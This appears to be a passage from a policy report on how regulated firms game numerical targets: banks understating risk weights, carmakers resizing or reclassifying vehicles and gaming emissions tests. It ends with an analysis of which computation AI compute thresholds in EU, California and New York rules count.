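Supervisors can compare banks' estimates more directly by giving several banks the same list of borrowers, which removes the effect of differences between the banks' own portfolios. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this with a hypothetical portfolio and reported in 2010 that the banks' models implied a wide range of capital requirements for it. The European Banking Authority instead compared the real portfolios of 89 banks. Its interim finding in February 2013 was that almost 30 per cent of the variation in risk weights could not be explained by differences in the underlying business, according to Mariathasan and Merrouche's summary of their research for the policy site VoxEU.

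The banking industry cites much the same figure in its own defence. If up to three quarters of the variation reflects real differences in risk, as Europe Economics reports from the Basel Committee's work, then most of the system is working as designed. Legitimate differences in method or national supervision could explain some of the rest. But if every bank understated its risk by the same proportion, their estimates would agree, and benchmarking them against each other would not reveal the problem.

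Two studies use real loans and still hold the borrower constant. Behn and colleagues used Germany's gradual introduction of Basel II. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data applied to use internal ratings, and supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, over up to five years. During the transition, a bank therefore had some loans under internal ratings and others still under the standard approach. It reported default probabilities for both groups, but only those for loans under internal ratings affected its capital requirement.

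Many German companies borrowed from several of these banks, so Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year when only one bank's loan had moved to internal ratings. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, since a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. Estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower on loans where they determined the capital requirement. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for each bank's general tendency to give high or low estimates. If the median estimate of 0.38 per cent was too low by that much, the correct capital requirement was 12.5 to 17.5 per cent higher than the actual one.

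*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares different banks' risk estimates for the same loan in the United States. American regulators collect data on large syndicated loans, and from 2009 they required banks adopting Basel II to report their risk estimates for each one every quarter. The sample covers 15 banks and 14,870 loan facilities between 2010 and 2013. On average, the default estimates of the lowest bank were 25 per cent below the median of the banks reporting on the same loan, and those of the highest were 69 per cent above it.

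A change in a bank's mix of loans cannot explain gaps of this kind, but it may explain some of the fall in banks' overall average risk weights that Mariathasan and Merrouche found, because a bank can buy safer assets and also understate their risk.

### Better measurement

Lower risk estimates could also be more accurate. Plosser and Santos cannot tell whether they are, because they compare banks' estimates with those of other banks. Behn and colleagues could check the estimates against actual defaults.

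In every year from 2008 to 2012, more borrowers defaulted in the internal-ratings portfolios than the banks had predicted. The average estimate was 1.8 per cent, while the yearly default rate was between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent. Some underestimation is normal at the start of a recession, because models are fitted to past data. But the same banks' estimates for loans under the standard approach were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The underestimation occurred where a low estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold, and it persisted through the recovery.

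It was also proportionally largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. Behn and colleagues sorted nearly 238,000 observations of loans under internal ratings into four equal groups by reported default probability, then recalculated the capital requirement using actual defaults.

**Reported and actual risk in German banks' internal-ratings loans, 2008–2012**

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required per 100 lent, from estimates | Capital required per 100 lent, from actual defaults |
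|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

In the safest group, the banks' average estimate of the default rate was 0.06 per cent, while the actual rate was 0.53 per cent. An error of that size is hard to notice in a small portfolio. With 100 independent borrowers and a true default rate of 0.53 per cent, a bank would see no defaults in nearly six years out of ten, so a supervisor would have little reason to object to the estimate. With accurate estimates, the banks would have needed a further €34.7 billion of capital across all four groups, or 76 per cent more than they had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. About €24 billion of that came from the safest group. The calculation is rough and covers five unusual years, so the pattern is more reliable than the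 exact total.

Interest rates are also evidence against the explanation that banks were measuring risk better. Banks charged an average of 8.8 per cent on loans under internal ratings and 7.9 per cent on other loans, and the difference held for loans to the same company. Lenders who thought the loans under internal ratings were safer would have little reason to charge more for them. The German register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only about 11,800 of the observations. Where they could check the inferred rates against actual rates, they matched closely.

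Mariathasan and Merrouche looked at banks that failed or needed rescue between 2007 and 2010. Among banks without internal ratings, the average risk weight rose as failure approached, as one would expect. Among those with approved models it did not rise, and in the weakly capitalised ones it fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Supervisors watching the official ratio would have had less warning from the banks using the more sophisticated method.

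There is nevertheless good evidence that internal models capture some real differences in risk. *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights* (Bruno, Corielli and colleagues, 2026) compared the average risk weights of 43 large European banks from 2008 to 2014 with how volatile investors believed the banks' assets to be. It estimated this volatility from share prices by treating a bank's shares as an option on its assets. Risk weights had no significant relation to volatility across the whole sample, but the two rose together among banks with internal models. The link held for the banks with the least capital and during the financial crisis, when banks should have been most tempted to understate risk. It was stronger at banks that used the advanced version for more of their corporate lending and weaker at those that used it for more of their retail lending.

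These results are compatible with the German ones because a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of all of them. If every bank with internal ratings reported half its true risk, the riskier banks would still report more than the safer ones, and Bruno and colleagues would still find their correlation. They also found that average risk weights were around 42 per cent at banks with internal models and 58 per cent at the others, and they accept that better information and strategic reductions can coexist. Behn and colleagues found the same combination in individual loans. Models that supervisors had approved distinguished future defaulters from other borrowers better than models awaiting approval did, but their estimates were too low on average.

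A minimum capital ratio depends on the level of the risk weights, so a bank that ranks its loans perfectly but halves every weight needs only half the capital the rule was meant to require. But replacing internal models with fixed weights would bring back some of the incentives of Basel I, as Bruno and colleagues point out. In their sample, investors could learn almost nothing from the weights of banks under the standard approach. This finding is limited because only about a fifth of their observations come from banks without internal models.

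### Mistakes or strategy

Honest modelling mistakes should not depend on how much a bank gains from them. All three studies that report understatement therefore test whether risk estimates are lowest where banks have the strongest incentive to understate risk.

A shortage of capital gives banks the clearest incentive to understate risk. Among German loans under internal ratings, banks with lower capital ratios gave lower default estimates for the same company in the same year. In the best-capitalised quarter of the sample, the bias reversed and banks overestimated defaults. Plosser and Santos found that a capital ratio one percentage point lower went with a default estimate 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the median estimate. Reverse causation would have produced the opposite pattern, because understating risk raises a bank's reported capital ratio.

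Plosser and Santos followed the same banks over time to try to rule out the possibility that banks with little capital are simply more optimistic. A bank's risk estimates still rose and fell with its capital. They also allowed for the possibility that banks with little capital join only the loans they think are underpriced. The relation was stronger for loans that made up more of a bank's portfolio, where a low estimate reduces required capital more, and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. Estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest those banks charged, which suggests the banks knew things about their borrowers that they left out of the figures they gave regulators.

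The amount of capital a biased estimate saves is less certain. Cutting a default probability from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent lowers the risk weight on a typical loan in Plosser and Santos's sample from 90 to 75 per cent. Their 2014 paper puts the largest effect on risk-weighted assets at 33 per cent, whereas slides for *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* give a maximum of 20 per cent. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, in which their estimates did not yet determine capital, so they had a reason to develop models that would suit them later but had not yet saved any capital.

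One test of whether banks understated risk to save capital is weaker than it looks. The curve that converts a bank's risk estimate into a risk weight is steep for safe borrowers, so a small change in the estimate saves a lot of capital. Behn and colleagues therefore expected the most understatement for safe borrowers, and found it. Plosser and Santos started from the same curve but expected the most understatement for risky borrowers, because banks must change those estimates more to save the same amount, and their results also matched their prediction. The findings may be compatible, since the studies measure bias differently, partly in proportions and partly in percentage points. But if the same incentive can explain both patterns, neither is strong evidence of that motive.

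Mariathasan and Merrouche used differences in supervision to test whether banks lowered their risk weights strategically or by mistake. Closer supervision should restrain a strategic choice, while unnoticed errors should be about as common everywhere. After banks' internal models were approved, risk weights fell less in countries with stricter rules for external auditors and more where one supervisor oversaw many banks with such models. This suggests a strategic choice, although good supervisors may also catch honest errors. Another of their tests is inconclusive. Weakly capitalised banks did not end up with more bad loans after approval, which could mean that their models were sound and their reports biased, or that they were slow to admit which loans had gone bad.

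The German data suggest how the understatement came about. It arose in new lending; banks did not lower their estimates when they moved existing loans to internal ratings. Behn and colleagues compared loans made in the year after the reform with loans made in the year before it, all under internal ratings. By 2010, the estimates for the later loans fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than those for the earlier loans. The researchers interpret this as a sign that banks stopped entering unfavourable judgements about new borrowers into models that had worked well enough before. They say explicitly that their paper is not about fraud. A loan officer under pressure to save capital may give a borrower the benefit of the doubt, and over thousands of loans this adds up to a large bias without anyone ordering it.

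The studies largely rule out a changed mix of loans as the reason for differences in measured risk for the same borrower, and the German study makes it very hard to argue that better measurement was the cause in the period it covers. It is harder to tell strategy from error, because none of the studies had data on decisions inside a bank. The link with scarce capital appears in three separate datasets, and accident is a poor explanation for it, but it could also arise without a deliberate scheme.

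### The industry's rebuttal

The banks' best-known reply is a study by the consultancy Europe Economics. It reasoned that a bank gaming its risk weights would have to adjust its models, and that these adjustments should be concentrated at banks under pressure. Some banks publish a breakdown of the yearly change in their risk-weighted assets by cause, with one line for "model updates". The consultancy collected this figure for 40 European banks for 2014 and 16 for 2013, and half-yearly data for 11 of the largest. It then checked whether model updates were related to each bank's profitability, cost of capital and margin above the regulatory minimum.

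It found none, and called the result "wholly inconsistent with the hypothesis that this is common practice". It also pointed out that model updates can increase risk weights. In 2014, model updates added £11.9 billion to Barclays' credit-risk-weighted assets, which had started the year at £442.5 billion.

The study is useful evidence that banks in 2013 and 2014 were not routinely rewriting their models whenever capital ran short. Supervisors have to approve material changes, so this would have been a conspicuous way to cheat. But the study would miss the behaviour that Behn and colleagues describe. A bank that keeps its model but enters inputs that make new borrowers look safer than they are reports no model update. The loans appear under "asset size", the line for growth in the business, where Europe Economics expected little room for manipulation. A bank that built favourable assumptions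 into its model before approval would also have no update to report. The figure is also net, so a reduction for one group of loans can cancel an increase for another. Publication was voluntary at the time, and banks with something to hide had less reason to publish.

### Penalties for estimates that prove too low

Plosser and Santos noted that the rules for loans specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. The Basel Committee later added a leverage ratio and an output floor, which are cruder limits that do not rely on a bank's own estimates. The rules for trading had long included a penalty. A bank estimates how much it could lose on its holdings of shares, bonds and derivatives, and its capital requirement is a multiple of that estimate, starting at three. If actual losses exceed the estimate too often, the multiple rises to as much as four, and the supervisor may require a new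 model.

*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) found that the penalty for under-reporting trading risk, an extra capital charge, was too weak to deter banks. This was despite the fact that trading risk should be easier to check than lending risk, because trading losses show up within days and a default may take years. Sizova collected reports of model changes at 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019. Banks that had underestimated their losses more often were less likely to report switching to a model that would raise their capital requirement. In 2013 American regulators changed the rules to capture trading risk better. Afterwards the banks reported 35 per cent less risk, and cases in which they had understated it rose by half. The Basel Committee's 2019 revision halved the extra capital charge.

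## How carmakers changed vehicle size, weight and class to face easier fuel-economy targets

Carmakers have made vehicles larger or heavier, or adjusted them until they counted as trucks, to face easier fuel-economy targets. These changes alter the product itself, whereas a bank that understates its risk changes only an estimate. Because cars can be weighed and measured, it is easier to see how firms respond to a numerical target here than in banking. The carmakers' response also depended heavily on whether the target changed gradually or in jumps.

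Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975 to reduce American dependence on foreign oil. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets them in miles per gallon (mpg). Each manufacturer must meet its standard on average across the vehicles it sells, so it can sell some models that fall below the standard if it sells enough that exceed it. Light trucks, a class that includes pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles, have a separate, easier standard.

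### Why the target came to depend on size

Until 2011, every manufacturer faced the same standard for cars, 27.5 mpg. Moore (2011), in *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles*, describes two objections that critics raised. The first was that a company could meet the standard by building smaller, lighter cars, which might protect their occupants less well in a crash. The second was that the burden fell mostly on American manufacturers, which specialised in large vehicles, while companies that already sold small cars had little to do.

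*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) explains the fairness problem in terms of cost. If a Honda Accord with a 3.5-litre engine and a smaller Volkswagen Jetta have to reach the same mpg, the Accord needs a much bigger improvement, and the last part of that improvement will be expensive. Society could save the same fuel for less money if the Accord had to improve less and the Jetta more, which is roughly the effect of a target that falls as vehicle size increases.

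NHTSA based the new targets on a vehicle's footprint, the rectangle between the points where its four tyres touch the ground:

Footprint = wheelbase × track width

The United States based its targets on a vehicle's footprint, which is the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) multiplied by the track width (the distance between the left and right wheels). Europe, Japan and China used weight instead. According to Resources' *Research Questions for the Midterm CAFE Review*, one argument for footprint was that it keeps the incentive to build with lighter materials. Under a weight-based rule, a manufacturer that replaces steel with aluminium gets a stricter target. Some foreign manufacturers suspected that the United States had chosen footprint to protect its makers of big pickups, but ICCT's *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die* rejects that view.

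The safety argument for size-based targets is weaker than the fairness argument. Larger cars are safer for the people inside them but more dangerous for everyone else on the road. Ito and Sallee think advocates of these targets overlooked the danger to others, and they cite the economist Mark Jacobsen, who found the footprint rule roughly neutral for safety overall.

### One car, before and after

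For cars of model year 2012 with a footprint, F, between 41 and 56 square feet, the regulation set the target as follows:

1 / target in mpg = 0.0005308 × F + 0.006057

The gallons of fuel a car was allowed to burn per mile rose in a straight line with its footprint between 41 and 56 square feet. The target stayed at about 36 mpg for cars below that range and about 28 mpg for cars above it. The targets planned for 2025 ran from nearly 62 mpg for the smallest cars to 46 mpg for the largest, according to *Four proposals to improve the design of fuel economy standards*.

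Suppose a car has a wheelbase of 108 inches and a track width of 60 inches. Its footprint is 6,480 square inches, or 45 square feet, and it exactly meets its target of 33.4 mpg. Suppose the manufacturer then lengthens the wheelbase by 2.4 inches, which increases the footprint to 46 square feet, and the extra metal makes the car burn 1 per cent more fuel.

**A model year 2012 car before and after a one-square-foot increase in footprint**

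| | 45 square feet | 46 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 33.4 mpg | 32.8 mpg |
| Actual fuel economy | 33.4 mpg | 33.1 mpg |
| Fuel the target allows over 12,000 miles | 359 gallons | 366 gallons |
| Fuel the car burns over 12,000 miles | 359 gallons | 363 gallons |

The new version burns almost 4 gallons more a year, yet it beats its target, which the old version only just met. The manufacturer can use that margin to leave out a fuel-saving component or to sell a few more vehicles with poor fuel economy.

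It can do so because the law compares averages. Each company's standard is the average of its models' targets, weighted by sales. NHTSA averages the fuel allowed per mile, so the formula divides by the targets:

Company standard = total vehicles / Σ (vehicles of each model / target of that model)

If the manufacturer sells 100,000 of this car and 50,000 of a 53-square-foot sedan with a target of 29.2 mpg, the redesign lowers its overall standard from 31.9 mpg to 31.5 mpg, even though the sedan is unchanged.

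Ito and Sallee treat a sloping target as a hidden subsidy for size. If one mpg of slack is worth λ dollars per car to a manufacturer, an extra square foot is worth λ times the slope of the target. In 2012 the fine for missing the standard was $5.50 per car for each tenth of an mpg, which implies a λ of $55. An extra square foot lowers the target by 0.58 mpg, worth $32, but the heavier body lowers fuel economy by 0.33 mpg, worth $18, so the manufacturer gains $14 a car. No company would redesign a car for $14, though it might choose the longer of two wheelbases it was already considering. The true value of λ was probably higher, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced parallel greenhouse-gas limits with harsher penalties.

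Carmakers could gain far more under other rules. In Japan, targets fell in steps as vehicle weight rose, so adding a few kilograms could move a car into an easier category. In the United States, a manufacturer could also change a vehicle's legal class from car to light truck.

**How far three design changes lowered a fuel-economy target**

| Change | Target before | Target after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
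| Slope: a US car grows from 45 to 46 square feet (2012) | 33.4 mpg | 32.8 mpg | 2% |
| Step: a Japanese car grows from 1,510 to 1,520 kg (standard in use until 2010) | 13.0 km per litre | 10.5 km per litre | 19% |
| Class: a US car of 46 square feet becomes a light truck (2012) | 32.8 mpg | 27.9 mpg | 15% |

### Growth along the American slope

The best-known estimate of how much American vehicles would grow comes from a simulation in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012). In it, competing manufacturers could change the dimensions of 473 vehicles, add fuel-saving technology, trade acceleration for fuel economy, and adjust prices. The model solves for an equilibrium, a set of designs and prices at which no manufacturer could earn more by changing its own designs or prices.

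Nobody knew exactly how much buyers would pay for size or acceleration, so Whitefoot and Skerlos tried a wide range of values. Science & Enterprise, a news site, reported that vehicles grew in 20 of the 21 scenarios. In the exception, buyers cared little about size and a lot about acceleration. In the others, the average vehicle grew by 2 to 32 per cent, or 1 to 16 square feet, and light trucks grew more than cars. This growth cancelled 1 to 4 mpg of the improvement that the standards were meant to bring. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, gives the loss as 1 to 4 per cent, but the study gives it in mpg. For a fleet that averages in the low thirties of mpg, the loss is roughly 3 to 12 per cent.

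A range that wide shows that the incentive exists but leaves its effect very uncertain. Skerlos guessed that the truth was "probably somewhere in the middle".

Evidence from vehicles that companies actually built is thinner and points to a smaller effect. A smooth slope has no particular size at which altered cars should cluster, so a researcher can't identify them from one year of market data. Jean (2015), in *Do Footprint-based CAFE Standards Make Car Models Bigger?*, instead used a difference-in-differences test, which compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change over the same period in a less exposed group. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a rise in petrol prices, cancels out. Jean found some statistically significant growth in the footprints of individual models, but only when assuming that the effect increased with market share. Because the result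 depends on that assumption, it only weakly supports the simulation, though the test could easily miss a small effect.

The average footprint of new American vehicles grew from about 49 square feet in 2008 to about 51 in 2020, according to federal data. This increase of roughly 4 per cent is near the bottom of the simulated range, and part of it came from buyers switching from sedans to larger kinds of vehicle.

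### Jumping a step in Japan

Japan has had weight-based fuel-economy standards since 1979. Under the version in use until 2010, the target was 13.0 km per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for one of 1,520 kg. Adding another 100 kg did not lower the target further, because the next step was at 1,770 kg. A manufacturer adding weight to get an easier target should therefore stop at the step or just past it. A cluster of models there, which economists call bunching, is hard to explain in any other way.

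Ito and Sallee looked for bunching in government data on every new vehicle model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, which covered about 1,100 to 1,700 variants a year. They sorted the variants into 10 kg weight bins and fitted a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the bins at the steps. The curve estimates how many variants there would be at each weight if the steps did not matter, and the excess at a step is the actual count minus that estimate.

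This first estimate is too high because the extra cars at a step would otherwise have been somewhere else on the curve. Ito and Sallee raised the curve below each step until the expected total matched the actual total. The shortfall in each lighter bin then shows roughly how far the cars had moved. They assumed that a car had moved up by one step at most, so their estimate of the added weight is a minimum.

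At the 1,520 kg step, the curve implies about 104 variants from 2001 to 2008. There were about 389, or 3.75 times as many, and the extra cars had gained an average of 115 kg. At 2,020 kg there were 8.5 times as many variants as the curve implies. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10 per cent of all vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kg.

Buyers' preferences do not explain these clusters. In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with narrower steps at mostly different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. Buyers' preferred weight would not have shifted from 1,520 to 1,540 kg in the same year that the regulation changed. The clusters also sat in the 10 kg bin right at each step, which means manufacturers could control weight very precisely.

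The narrower steps seem to have helped somewhat. At 1,540 kg, the new target fell by only 8 per cent, from 14.4 to 13.2 km per litre. The excess across all steps came to about 10 per cent of all variants under the old schedule and about 6 per cent under the new one. Some of the drop may only reflect the time carmakers need to redesign a car, and a new subsidy for models that beat their targets complicates the comparison.

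Besides burning more fuel, heavier vehicles kill people in accidents more often. Ito and Sallee used an American estimate of this effect to calculate that the added weight would cause roughly 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars, a loss worth about $1 billion. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that the altered models sold as well as the rest. They could not confirm this because their data list models without sales figures.

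They also simulated other designs for the rule. Weight-based targets did better than a single target that every manufacturer had to meet alone, because they spread the cost more evenly. A single target did better still if companies that beat it could sell their surplus to companies that fell short. Such trading evens out costs without giving anyone a reason to add weight. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports the same conclusion about American footprint targets. Since 2007, however, US law has required NHTSA to base the standards on some attribute of the vehicle, so the agency could not return to a single target without a change in the law.

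A compute threshold is a step with no slope on either side, so any gaming of it should resemble Japan's more than America's.

### Turning a car into a truck

The boundary between cars and light trucks is also a step, but it involves several measurements. A vehicle can qualify as a light truck by its ability to carry cargo or to drive off-road. To qualify by its off-road ability, it needs four-wheel drive or a high gross weight, and it must pass four of five measurements of shape and clearance listed by the analysis firm S&P Global. Three are angles that show how steep a slope or bump the vehicle can cross without scraping its front, rear or underside. The other two are ground clearance under the body and under the axles.

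In January 2004, *The New York Times* reported that Subaru was altering its Outback sedan and wagon, partly by raising their ground clearance, so that both would count as light trucks. The cars did not need to carry or tow anything more to qualify.

Carmakers still gained from such a change after targets came to depend on footprint, because trucks had a separate curve with lower targets. In model year 2012, a car of 46 square feet had a target of 32.8 mpg, while a light truck of the same size had a target of 27.9. The car would have needed another 10 square feet to get a target that low while still classed as a car. Suppose a crossover (a tall vehicle on a car's frame) of this size gets 30 mpg. If it is classed as a car, it misses its target by 2.8 mpg and lowers its maker's car average. With the same fuel use, it beats its target by 2.1 mpg if it is classed as a truck, and helps offset pickups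 that use more fuel.

In federal data, light trucks rose from a little over a third of new vehicles in 2012 to more than 60 per cent in 2021. Cuccio (2026), in *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule*, calls the distinction between cars and light trucks a loophole in which most manufacturers have found refuge. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, made a similar point in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026). It said new definitions would "eliminate the incentive to add equipment and alter designs for classification purposes", and that the existing ones discouraged hatchbacks, wagons and small vehicles in general. The department had an interest in criticising the old definitions because it was defending its own new rule, but its statement also amounts to a regulator's admission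 that its boundary had shaped the vehicles carmakers built.

### How much buyers wanted larger vehicles

The Japanese data allow a rough estimate of how much regulation contributed to the growth in vehicle weight. The average variant on sale weighed 1,241 kg in 2001 and 1,477 kg in 2013, an increase of 236 kg. If 10 per cent of vehicles gained 110 kg because of the steps, that raised the average by about 11 kg, less than a twentieth of the total increase. The bunching estimate is a minimum, and the averages are not weighted by sales. Even so, buyers' tastes, safety equipment and a changing range of models must account for most of the increase.

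In the American case, it is harder to separate the effect of the standards from that of demand. Large vehicles were popular and profitable before footprint targets existed, and cheap petrol in the mid-2010s made them more so. When Ford announced in 2018 that it would stop selling most of its sedans in North America, it cited falling demand. *Fuel Standards Are Supersizing Our Vehicles*, from EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, treated the decision as a warning about the standards.

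Both could be true, because a rule also affects what buyers choose by changing prices. A small car with a demanding target needs more fuel-saving technology, which raises a low price by a larger percentage than a high one. If a buyer then picks a crossover instead, the sale counts as demand for crossovers. Whitefoot and Skerlos's results depend so heavily on what buyers want because manufacturers enlarge vehicles most readily when customers would pay for the extra size anyway. Gaming is clearest at Japan's steps and in cases like the Outback. Along the American slope, it is mixed with decisions that companies might have made without the rule.

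### Gaming the test in Europe

A manufacturer can also influence the measurement instead of changing the vehicle. The European Union limits the carbon dioxide that new cars emit per kilometre, which for a given fuel is proportional to the amount burned. Its targets depend on vehicle mass and are adjusted periodically for the fleet's average mass. Each model's official figure comes from a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds.

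The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars in its series *From Laboratory to Road*. In 2001 new cars burned about 8 per cent more fuel on the road than in the test. By 2017 they burned about 39 per cent more. Official emissions of new cars fell by about 30 per cent over those years, so the real reduction was much smaller:

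0.70 × 1.39 / 1.08 ≈ 0.90

Real emissions fell by about 10 per cent, and two thirds of the official progress existed only in the laboratory.

A constant gap between test results and fuel use on the road would not be evidence of gaming, because the old test used slow acceleration and kept the air conditioning off, and no driver matches that. But the gap grew between 2001 and 2017, although the test changed little and drivers did not become 30 per cent more wasteful. Some of the growth came from technology that does better in the test than on the road, such as systems that switch off the engine when the car stops. Much of the rest came from how manufacturers prepared the test cars, which was mostly legal but saved customers no fuel. The rules left them room to tape over gaps in the bodywork, pump up the tyres, choose favourable temperatures and use every permitted tolerance.

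The EU began replacing the test with a longer, faster one in 2017, and it required new cars to carry meters that record their actual fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission published results for cars first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 per cent more than their official figures, a smaller gap than under the old test. Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge, emitted about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because owners charged them far less often than the test procedure assumed.

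### The American standards in December 2026

In July 2025 Congress set the civil penalty for missing a CAFE standard to zero as part of a budget law. NHTSA then relaxed the standards in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which covers model years 2022 to 2031. The agency's head signed the final rule on 25 September, and it was to take effect 60 days after publication, at the end of November.

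NHTSA expects the new standards to produce a fleet average of about 34.9 mpg in model year 2031, compared with 50.4 under the Biden administration's rule. The average in 2024 was about 30.1, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). Manufacturers have already sold the vehicles from earlier model years, so the rule mainly affects those from 2028 onwards. In February, the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all the agency's greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, which had run parallel to NHTSA's.

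The rule also changes the boundary between cars and light trucks from 2030. Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *NHTSA Proposed Rule Light Duty Vehicle Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards* shows that the agency had first planned this for 2028. The December 2025 proposal would drop axle clearance from the off-road route and require vehicles to pass all four remaining measurements. S&P Global also describes a proposed new route based on a "work factor", a sum of the weight a vehicle can carry and the weight it can tow, with towing counting for more. Requiring all four measurements would make it harder to turn a car into a truck with small changes. But the work factor would give manufacturers another number to aim at, and they might find it cheaper to add towing capacity than to change a vehicle's body.

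Gibson Dunn's *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* (2025) reports that the agency also proposed changing the relation between footprint and target and ending the trading of credits between manufacturers. DLA Piper's *NHTSA proposes major reduction in fuel economy standards* (2025) says trading would end in model year 2028. On Ito and Sallee's analysis, this would remove the method of evening out costs that doesn't distort vehicle design. The loss is small while the fine is zero, because a company that pays nothing for missing its target has little reason to buy credits.

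The same reasoning applies to size and class. With no fine, λ is close to zero, so a manufacturer gains almost nothing from a longer wheelbase or a higher ride, or from meeting the standard honestly. Experts quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* call the new standards seemingly inconsequential. Manufacturers may still plan for the return of fines, since a vehicle designed now will be on sale under a later Congress.

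Opponents sued within days. Five environmental and consumer groups asked a federal appeals court on 2 October to review the rule (St. John, 2026, *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules*). A coalition of 26 states, counties and cities also sued (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback of fuel-economy*). If the challengers win, the stricter standards could return, but the fine would stay at zero until Congress changed it.

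## What the compute count leaves out

The amount of computation attributed to an AI model depends on what the regulator decides to count. A developer may train a model in several stages, on text that another model wrote, starting from parameters that another company paid to train. If the count leaves out something that makes models more capable, developers can build stronger models without raising the total, whether or not they mean to avoid the law.

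The EU AI Act bases its threshold on "cumulative" training compute. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes in this total any computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They do not bind developers, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. For its lower threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations, it counts only the computation that directly updates the parameters.

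In a study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues proposed a different test. They would count computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training material tied to the model's state at that moment. They would exclude computation for producing material that could be reused to train other models.

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that California's threshold includes fine-tuning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York has since adopted California's approach to defining a frontier model.

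**Which computation goes into the count**

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | In | In | In |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In | In | In |
| Generating synthetic data | In, unless the data are public | Out, if other models could use the data | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Out | Out | Not mentioned |
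| Running the teacher | Not named, but probably in | In | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Out | Usually out | Not mentioned |
| Earlier training of a reused model | In | In, but for some combined models only the largest part | In |
| Use after release (inference) | Out | Out | Not mentioned |

### Training after pre-training

When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI wrote its article on compute-based policies with staff of Google DeepMind, which these laws regulate. One of the three issues the article raises is that the same amount of compute adds more capability in some stages of training than in others.

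In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably made by giving GPT-4o a relatively small amount of this training. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 50 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test. o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. The comparison overstates the effect of training, because o1 also did more computation for each answer. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, using about a fifth as much computation as the model's pre-training.

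The Commission and California both count reinforcement learning compute, but they give it the same weight as pre-training compute. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning has a total of 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. Its model may still reason far better than a competitor's model that was pre-trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and not trained further.

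Counting compute also takes more care for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, because the model may use most of it to generate attempts. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its search for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. A regulator who counted only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the positions it generated were useful mainly to AlphaGo Zero itself. The search would also count under the Commission's general rule.

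### Synthetic data and reward models

Epoch AI also raises the issue that developers use computation outside both pre-training and later training of the model itself, for example to generate synthetic data. A strong model can write clear explanations and worked solutions that are rare on the internet, and a new model can learn more from these than from the same amount of ordinary text. Generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget, though phi-4 is known for using an unusually large share of synthetic data.

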